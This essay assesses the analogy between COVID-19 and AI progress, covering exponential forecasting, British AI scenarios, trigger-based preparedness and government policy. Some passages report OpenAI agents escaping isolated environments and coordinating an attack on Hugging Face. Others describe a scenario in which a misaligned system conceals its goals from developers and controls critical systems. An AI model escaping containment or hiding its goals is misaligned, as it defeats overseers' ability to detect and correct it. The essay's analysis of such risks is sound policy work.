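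The journalist Ezra Klein used COVID-19 to explain exponential growth in a 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* He imagined a single case, with cases doubling every three days. That gives about a thousand cases after 30 days, a million after 60 and a billion after 90. He said AI developers think their systems are on a similar curve. But he stressed that the "scaling laws" behind this belief, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, are only observations made over a few years.

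Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared people who were calling AI a bubble to the politicians and journalists who had treated a pandemic as a remote possibility when the trend already made it obvious. His September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, extended METR's chart of task lengths and predicted that models would be able to work alone for eight hours by the middle of 2026. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, though only for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Exponentially counterintuitive* recommends writing down such predictions and checking them later, and suggests that the debate about COVID-19 would have been better if policymakers and commentators had done so.

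*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with a similar argument. When the virus had infected only about 300 people outside China, newspapers quoted experts who thought it was too soon to be alarmed, while people who trusted the exponential curve correctly predicted millions of infections. But *Conflating Convenience with Correctness* points out that anyone could have fitted an exponential curve to the number of website visitors in 1999, just before the internet bubble burst. Trusting the curve looks like a good method partly because people remember the times it worked.

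The most widely read version of the comparison came in February 2026 from Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He said AI was already doing all the technical work of his job, and he expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within a few years. He advised readers to pay for a good AI model, practise with it for an hour a day and save money. The essay has reportedly been viewed more than 80 million times (Wikipedia, *Something Big Is Happening*).

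Chilson and Frazier (2026), in their reply to Shumer, *Something big is happening in AI*, complained that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people. They prefer to think of AI as a tool that ordinary people direct. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while purchasing departments, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations slow the adoption of AI. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, added that anyone could catch COVID-19, whereas patients still want a human surgeon to operate. These are good objections to Shumer, who was writing about jobs, but they matter less for Clark's warning, because slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold back criminals.

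### How fast is too fast

Klein's doubling time was three days, while METR measures the doubling time of AI task lengths in months. Slower growth gives governments more time to respond, but they also take longer to pass a law than to order a lockdown. The growth during a government's delay depends on the length of the delay divided by the doubling time. The table compares Britain's ten days of hesitation in March 2020 with a two-year wait for a law on AI.

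| Delay | Doubling time | Doublings during the delay | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days, COVID-19 in March 2020 | 2.7 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Two years, AI at METR's long-run rate | 196.5 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Two years, AI at METR's latest rate | 3.6 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

By this measure Clark's comparison is fair. A legislature that takes two years to regulate AI is about as slow as the British government was in March 2020, and possibly much slower, relative to the speed of what each is responding to. The measurements are poor in both cases, because Britain had too few tests and METR has had too few hard tasks.

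But exponential growth means less for AI than for a virus. Twice as many infections means twice as many sick people, however the numbers are plotted, while the shape of AI's progress depends on the scale used to measure it. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every few months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Clark showed at Oxford, covers many of the same models and has risen in a fairly straight line since 2024. So Clark can say that one measure of AI is growing exponentially, but he can't say that AI itself is, as he could of a virus.

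### Whether the growth will stop

Coogan dislikes the comparison mainly because COVID-19 did not keep growing exponentially. Infections follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. AI will meet bottlenecks too, and Coogan expects its effects on society to arrive as a series of S-curves, with time to adjust.

He is right that the growth can't go on forever, but that doesn't mean it will stop before AI becomes dangerous. COVID-19 flattened only after it had killed millions of people.

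In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's task-length estimates for 15 leading models to find out where on the curve AI is. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and co-authors chose it to minimise that error, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the task lengths.

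The forecast soon failed. An S-curve of this kind is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and could complete tasks of about three hours, so the ceiling should have been no higher than about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten, ahead of repeated official forecasts that solar power's growth would level off.

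Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies a system's basic ability by its skill at reasoning, and gives each its own S-curve. If one is still climbing when the other flattens, the product can look exponential for years. COVID-19 cases followed a similar pattern when a new variant started a wave just as the last one was ending. The model's curve stays close to METR's forecast until July 2026 and then flattens. By November the best systems could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so there is no sign of flattening yet. But Ge and colleagues may still be right that progress will stop if researchers run out of breakthroughs. They accept that the data alone can't rule out either kind of curve.

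Forecasters understand what drives an epidemic better than they understand what drives AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster who knows how quickly a virus spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many can still catch it can estimate roughly when growth in cases will slow. AI forecasters know what a data centre costs, but they don't know why scaling laws work or whether they will stop working. In *Where AI predictions go wrong*, Piper (2024) thought there was too much confidence both among people who expect larger models to reach human-level intelligence and among those who expect them to fall short.

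Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. On one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted *n* years has a probability of *n*/(*n* + *t*) of lasting at least another *t* years. AI companies have been scaling up their models for about seven years, since 2019, which gives a 50% chance of at least seven more years and a 78% chance of at least two more. The rule is only a way to make consistent guesses about a trend we don't understand, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who is sure that AI will stall next year.

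### From growth to harm

With COVID-19, modellers could turn infections into expected deaths, and so estimate how many deaths a week's delay would add. No such conversion exists for AI. If the length of the tasks AI can complete grows 13-fold, the harm it does might hardly change, or it might grow far more than 13-fold.

Harm from AI might also come all at once. Amodei told Klein that the technology improves smoothly but that its effects on the public are "spiky" and very hard to predict. Models got steadily better through 2021 and 2022 while few people paid attention, and then ChatGPT came out. Danger may appear just as suddenly. If a model is slightly too weak to find unknown flaws in important software, its successor might be able to find them and do a great deal of damage. In an epidemic, deaths give a government a belated idea of how far the virus has spread. A government that waits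 for early deaths from AI might see none until something very bad happens. This is a good reason to prepare before there is visible harm, but it doesn't come from COVID-19, where the harm was visible in Wuhan and Italy before it reached Britain.

The COVID-19 pandemic can show that governments respond slowly to a fast-growing threat, but it is no evidence about extinction. If everyone alive today caught a virus that killed 1% of those infected, 83 million people would die and more than 8.2 billion would survive. However late governments had acted in 2020, COVID-19 would not have killed everyone. The case that AI could do so has to rest on what AI systems might do.

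### Warnings and second chances

Governments had seen other epidemics before 2020, and South Korea and Taiwan acted quickly against COVID-19 because MERS and SARS had hurt them. AI has never caused a global disaster, but Clark told Inskeep and Al-Waheidi that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had opened "a window in which we can act". In that attack, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to escape environments meant to isolate them. Some of them then shared information and took on different roles.

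The agents' attack on Hugging Face is a better warning than a laboratory experiment because it happened in the real world. But it resembles the feared disaster less closely than SARS resembled COVID-19. SARS had already killed people, and it was easy to imagine a version that spread more easily. The agents would have needed several new abilities to take control of anything important and keep it. Warnings can also make people complacent when no disaster follows, as SARS and bird flu may have done in Britain.

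Britain also had several chances to respond to COVID-19, and did better at the later ones. Societies will probably get second chances after most disasters involving AI, such as an attack on banks or power stations. There would be no second chance after extinction, so nobody can rely on trial and error to prevent it.

### A virus has no makers

Clark warned his Oxford audience about standing by while "synthetic intelligences multiply". Viruses multiply by themselves, but AI systems multiply because companies build them and pay to run them. Clark's own company is one of the biggest of these. Unlike the spread of a virus, the progress he described in the lecture depends on investment, which has had to increase enormously. Amodei told Klein in 2024 that models at the time cost around $100 million to train, that the next would cost about $1 billion, and that he expected costs of $5 billion or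 $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

Lazar and colleagues thought in 2023 that the future of AI was perhaps more within people's collective control than pandemics were. Clark's answer is that no single company controls it, since the others would carry on if Anthropic stopped. But one person who stays at home hardly slows a virus either, which is why governments eventually ordered everyone to do it. With AI, governments would have far fewer people to give orders to. softanimalsiyer, who heard Clark make this argument at Oxford, was not convinced and wondered why governments couldn't simply limit how much computing power a company may use to train a model. A handful of chip factories and data centres supply that power, and officials can measure it, whereas carbon emissions come from everywhere and are hard to see.

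The comparison fails partly because people want AI. They can make fortunes from it, and countries worry that their rivals will get ahead. Stopping AI would also mean giving up whatever good it might do. Catching COVID-19 had no such benefits. In these respects AI is more like nuclear weapons, which also have makers and rivals who don't want to stop first. Clark made that comparison in September, when he told NPR that the United States and the Soviet Union had found ways to talk about avoiding a catastrophe.

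Because AI has makers, acting in time would also mean something different. In 2020 it meant stopping the growth in infections. Clark mostly asked his audience to accept that AI will keep improving and to decide what to do with it. That is closer to Britain's influenza strategy, which assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, than to New Zealand's response. He may be right that a slowdown is out of reach, and he said an orderly one would probably be good. But anyone who takes COVID-19 seriously as a precedent should first ask whether people can slow AI's progress.

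### Alarms that proved too strong

A government can also act too soon. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of swine flu, and doctors found that the virus had infected about 200 others there. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base. About one in 100,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the campaign in December.

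A precaution can be the right decision even if the alarm turns out to be false. If it costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster is greater than C/L. A precaution that costs 1% as much as the disaster is worth taking at any probability above 1%, and if the probability is 2%, 49 out of 50 such alarms will be false. The mistake in 1976 was to take a more costly precaution than necessary. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, thought officials had decided more than they needed to. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for the virus to spread before vaccinating people.

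Some measures against COVID-19 were harmful or expensive too. Chilson and Frazier write that people's "panicked" behaviour was badly calibrated even for a real pandemic. They give no evidence, but there is some. A 2023 review by Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues found that children had lost about a third of a school year's learning, and Wood and colleagues estimated that Britain's restrictions cost many times more to extend a life than the health service normally pays. Acting late was partly to blame, however. According to Baroness Hallett, earlier voluntary measures might have shortened Britain's first lockdown or made it unnecessary.

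Early action on AI could also target the wrong danger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thought a law written then might have produced useless paperwork and missed what mattered most, so Anthropic supported only laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for compulsory testing, and worries that governments are at least a year behind. Waiting also suited Anthropic, which sells AI, but it is hard to predict what form a danger will take. Britain had centuries of experience with disease, yet it planned for an influenza pandemic and faced a coronavirus instead.

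A false alarm about AI could also last longer than one about a virus. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign ended within a year because the pandemic didn't come. If a government halted AI development and no disaster followed, some people would say that the halt had worked and others that it had never been necessary, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by counting cases.

### How much of Clark's inference survives

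Clark's argument for planning holds up almost entirely, because it depends so little on the comparison. Thinking through what AI might do takes very little effort, and it would be worth doing even if progress slowed next year. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes a forecaster who missed something crucial about both COVID-19 and AI and felt afterwards that a little more effort would have revealed it, though this may be hindsight. Clark's story about Mythos is better evidence than the pandemic because it is about AI. It is also a reason not to expect too much from planning, since his team saw the danger coming and was still not ready.

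A weaker version of the argument about acting late still holds. If AI's abilities can grow several-fold while a legislature debates them, a government that waits for obvious harm will be making rules for systems that are already out of date. This justifies taking inexpensive, reversible measures and deciding now what evidence would call for stronger ones. It doesn't establish how drastic the stronger measures should be or when to take them, because nobody knows how growth in AI's abilities translates into harm.

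COVID-19 also gives no reason to think that people who doubt Clark are repeating the mistake of those who dismissed the virus. People who doubted the swine flu warnings in 1976 were right. In January 2020, people could distinguish COVID-19 from that false alarm by looking at how the virus was spreading and whom it was killing. Claims about AI need their own evidence of the same kind.

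## What preparing for advanced AI would involve

After the Oxford lecture, Clark told Brendan McCord about a suggestion he had made to the British government. He said that if it had 10 to 20 people whose only job was to model "what happens if the technologists are right", Britain would be better prepared than any other country, "because so little work has happened". This wording comes from the Cosmos Institute transcript, but softanimalsiyer recorded him as saying that Britain would be better prepared than almost anyone else.

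Clark thought such work did not require a supercomputer. The team could start from simple assumptions, such as how quickly AI gets cheaper to run and how quickly it gets more capable, and work out the effects on the economy.

### What Britain already had

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was nearly three years old when Clark spoke. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind. Its roughly 100 staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. AISI studies the use of AI for hacking, dangerous science and other crime. It also studies manipulation, systems that escape control, and harms that emerge as AI spreads through society.

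Most of this work measures what models can do. Clark wanted people to take such measurements as given and work out what would happen to the country. AISI's Societal Resilience Team comes closer to doing this because it monitors how people use frontier models in different settings and gives the government risk assessments.

The UK's National Risk Register focuses on emergencies likely within two to five years, as the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis explained in *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 slower dangers. Asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios. But if Clark is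 right that AI will design its own successors by December 2028, loss of control could become an emergency within the two to five years that the National Risk Register covers.

Britain also had scenarios for AI in 2030, which the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on the long term, first wrote in 2023. It published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), less than four weeks after Clark's lecture, so the work must have been well advanced when he said that so little had happened. He may still be right that nobody worked on it full-time. The acknowledgements name nine people on the project, from three organisations.

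Other countries had less. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) credits AISI with inspiring similar bodies in the United States and China. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American one receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. Britain was therefore probably among the leading countries already, which makes Clark's claim easier to believe but less impressive. Being ahead of other countries is also a low standard, since Britain ranked second in the world for pandemic preparedness in 2019 and was still poorly prepared for COVID-19.

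### Choosing the scenarios

Planners usually prepare for several futures that differ in important ways, because a plan for only one depends on a single forecast being right. In 2023 the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and picked five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and whether countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

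For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a sixth factor and rewrote all the scenarios. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops. The 16 outside experts who advised on or reviewed the work included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
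| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | A fall in AI companies' value slows the economy for a time |
| Open Frontier | The same | Anyone can get powerful models, and attackers mostly outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Countries can't easily confirm that others follow safety rules |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Unemployment reaches recession levels and profits go abroad |
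| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | A misaligned system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

AI improves in all five scenarios, and even in Slow Burn it writes nearly all software by 2030. The office also concluded that AI could do serious harm without improving dramatically, and that without government intervention the harm might even be existential. Its experts were calmer in October 2023, when they said an existential threat could not be ruled out but was "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*. The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so we can't tell from the change of tone how far its estimate moved, if it had one. But the government published Take-Off under its own name, so at least on paper it is not in denial.

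The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against them. Officials ask how they would meet their objectives in each future, where their plans would fail, and what they would need to measure to tell which future was arriving. They can also start from the future they want and work backwards, or add a shock, such as discovering that safety tests don't work on very general systems.

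The Department of Health and Social Care has tried this. It took the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about what each would mean for patients and staff. The published case study explains the method but not which plans failed. By leaving out the two slow scenarios, the department did almost exactly what Clark recommends and assumed that the technologists are right. It therefore can't tell which of its preparations would waste money if the technologists are wrong.

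### From a scenario to a trigger

Turning a scenario into a plan means deciding what to measure, what result should prompt action, and who must then act. Suppose a ministry pays benefits through an old computer system. The figures in this example are invented, except for the doubling times.

A skilled attacker would need 40 hours to break into the system and shut it down. The ministry assumes that the danger begins when AI can succeed at such an attack in half of its attempts. Replacing the system takes nine months. Officials learn about a model's abilities four months after its makers do, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them and testers then need time to evaluate them.

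The planners first work out what would break. Payments would stop, people without savings would run out of money for food within days, and call-centre staff couldn't look anyone up. The ministry can keep an offline copy of last month's payments and arrange for the banks to repeat them, which is cheap enough to do immediately.

Replacing the system costs much more, so the ministry ties it to a trigger. If officials act when AI can complete attacks of T hours, and that length doubles every d months, the time they have left is

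d × log₂(40/T) − 4 months.

If the trigger is 10 hours and the doubling time is five months, AI reaches 40 hours two doublings, or ten months, after the trigger. Officials don't hear about the trigger for four months, which leaves them six months for a job that takes nine.

| Doubling time | Time left with a 10-hour trigger | Trigger that leaves nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12 months | 13 hours |
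| 5 months | 6 months | 6.6 hours |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2 hours |

These doubling times are realistic. In December 2025, AISI reported that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time was under five months by February, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. A ministry using the December figure would have thought it had three months to spare, but within weeks it would have been three months short.

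The trigger should give a named official the authority and money to start the replacement at once. If it only leads to a meeting, the ministry could delay, as British ministers did in autumn 2020 despite having the scientists' advice. Officials also need to decide beforehand what to do about an unclear result. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide a range to tell whether a model had passed 6.6 hours. Here a false alarm only means replacing an old system early, so the ministry should act if the trigger has probably been reached.

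Clark's assumption about cost helps show who the attackers will be. Suppose the first successful attack needs £16,000 of computing, and the price halves every six months. A hostile state can pay that immediately, but a petty criminal with £1,000 has to wait two years for the price to halve four times. Criminals also have to get past the safeguards on commercial models, unless they can download a model that is nearly as good. AISI has found that the gap between downloadable and closed models has narrowed considerably, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

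The ministry then has to rehearse, for example by switching off the payment system for a day to see whether the banks can repeat last month's payments. Britain plans a much larger rehearsal for 2027, when ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks, according to Defence Online (2026). Whether that exercise helps will depend on what officials fix afterwards. The government is also revising its War Books, the secret plans for a direct threat to Britain, which it last updated in 2004.

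Plans also need frequent revision. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI can, from 2029, complete projects that take an experienced person a month or longer. The best systems can already finish tasks that take a person a working week, and two more doublings at METR's latest rate would bring them to month-long tasks around the middle of 2027. Even if that rate doesn't carry over to messier work, three years is too long between editions.

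Setting a trigger for recursive self-improvement is much harder. A letter that AISI's directors sent to the prime minister in November contains a possible measure, the share of Anthropic's research tasks in which Claude models did most of the work under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. An official who had set the trigger at 10% and saw only those two figures would have had no concern in February and found the trigger far exceeded in August. The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

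### Anthropic and Mythos

Before it built Claude Mythos, Anthropic had most of what a forecasting team would want. Clark's team had written publicly that models seemed on course to reach the abilities of a state's hackers. Yet Clark judged its preparation insufficient when Mythos arrived early.

He didn't say what the preparation included or lacked, so it is hard to know which part failed. The team evidently chose the right threat and measured it, but it misjudged the timing and may never have decided what level of skill should trigger which response. On that reading, Anthropic was better placed than Britain in 2020, which had prepared for influenza, but both made the same mistake about speed.

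Clark concludes that everybody needs to do more of this work. His story only partly supports this, because a team that already had the data, the models and a strong motive was still surprised. More people drawing the same curve might have been surprised too. The benefits ministry example suggests instead setting the trigger early enough that an error of several months does no harm.

Outsiders are in a worse position than Anthropic was because they learn about a model later and can't decide when it comes out. Anthropic could respond to its surprise by showing Mythos only to selected partners at first, but a hospital can't make one of Anthropic's rivals, or a foreign company, wait while it repairs its computers.

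But a hospital also has an easier job. If it installs security updates promptly, keeps backups offline, and has practised working on paper, it doesn't need to know whether AI will become capable of dangerous hacking in March or October. Those measures work whenever the attack comes, and against human hackers too. Outsiders should probably spend less effort on predicting dates and more on precautions they would regret not having taken.

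### What governments have done since

Preparedness measures can help by giving earlier warning or speeding up the response. American states have mostly worked on warning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

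The 12 days between the two deadlines hardly matter for following the trend, since an ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 8% in that time, but they matter a great deal if AI agents have escaped and are still attacking somebody. In either state, the report arrives after something has gone wrong. If the incident was a near miss, the report can still help others prepare for the next one, provided somebody reads it and has the power to act on it.

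Britain had no AI bill in December 2025, when LabourList complained about the lack of one. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the American federal government early access to the most advanced models, up to 30 days before their release. A month is long enough to warn banks and software makers about a flaw, but not to replace an old payment system. The 30 days are also counted back from release, and by then a company may have been using the model internally for months.

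On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order says it requires no licence. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The United States has shown that it can stop a model within days, but nobody outside government can plan for this without knowing what would trigger it.

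Amodei welcomed the order and wants Congress to go further. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. This would improve both warning and response, because everyone would know the tests in advance and officials would not have to improvise their powers. It would also burden companies like his more than the laws Anthropic supported before.

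On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Clark had told the Observer in May that Britain needed a similar body, a Cobra committee for AI. Burnham had just received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which AISI's directors warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The week before, a cyberattack had forced some services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

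The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the journalist Tom Ough thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had needed an attack and a letter to prompt him. Burnham had been prime minister only since July, but government scientists had published *Take-Off* the month before he took office. This is awkward for Clark's proposal, because Britain already had people modelling what would happen if the technologists were right, and their work doesn't seem to have moved the prime minister until the attack.

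The new committee could speed up the response to an emergency because nobody will have to persuade the prime minister to attend, as someone apparently had to in February 2020. But 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, doesn't include any measurement that would require the committee to act.

Burnham also wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. Under the compact, people would keep control of AI and be able to step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good. Disclosure and checking would give earlier warning if countries enforced them. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and if the length of the hacking tasks AI attempts doubles every five months, those tasks would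 be five times as long by then. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit. AISI plans to publish draft standards sooner, but companies will be free to ignore them. The compact also needs the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The most practical British measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with cybersecurity in general. It would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres. The reports would give other likely victims an earlier warning and a better chance to respond. Ministers have promised only to review whether the bill should also cover government services, although hackers had just attacked one.

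### Objections to planning

Clark's team would take little effort away from present dangers, which is some people's objection to planning for speculative ones. AISI's budget is about $80 million for roughly 100 people. At that rate, which covers far more than salaries, 20 people would cost $16 million a year. Much of the larger spending also addresses present dangers. Britain's latest budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Straits Times reports that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

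The objection is stronger when it concerns ministers' attention, which a bigger budget can't increase. Burnham took office promising to concentrate on household concerns, and time spent on superintelligence leaves him less for those. A study of how machines might trade with each other in 2030 doesn't help someone whose benefits haven't arrived. This is a good reason not to involve ministers in most of the modelling until a trigger is near.

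Planners may also prepare for the wrong danger, as Britain did before COVID-19. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute warned that the next breakthroughs in AI are unlikely to come from larger models alone. They also expected breakthroughs from hybrid systems and specialised models. If they are right, Amodei's threshold of computing power could miss a small model that is dangerous in one field. Clark's proposed team has a similar weakness, because it would study only the future in which the technologists are right. It should also study futures in which they are wrong, if only to find out which precautions are worth having in either case.

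The hardest objection is that nobody can revise the plan after extinction. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary argues for prohibiting superintelligence altogether. The LabourList contributor also wants an international ban, with AISI as the British regulator.

A ban would itself need a lot of planning. Inspectors would have to know what to measure, and governments would have to agree on who acts when someone cheats. In Augmented Growth, the most cooperative of the five British scenarios, countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that others are following them. But the objection does show that response plans are the wrong tool for this danger. Any useful trigger has to stop development well before a system could cause extinction.

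On Odd Lots, Clark gave a hundredfold rise in misbehaviour as a reason to stop, which is a loose version of such a trigger. It would catch a system that misbehaves openly. In Take-Off, the misaligned system conceals its goals, its faults look like isolated incidents, and the repairs appear to work, so its developers could miss the problem even if they were watching for that rise.
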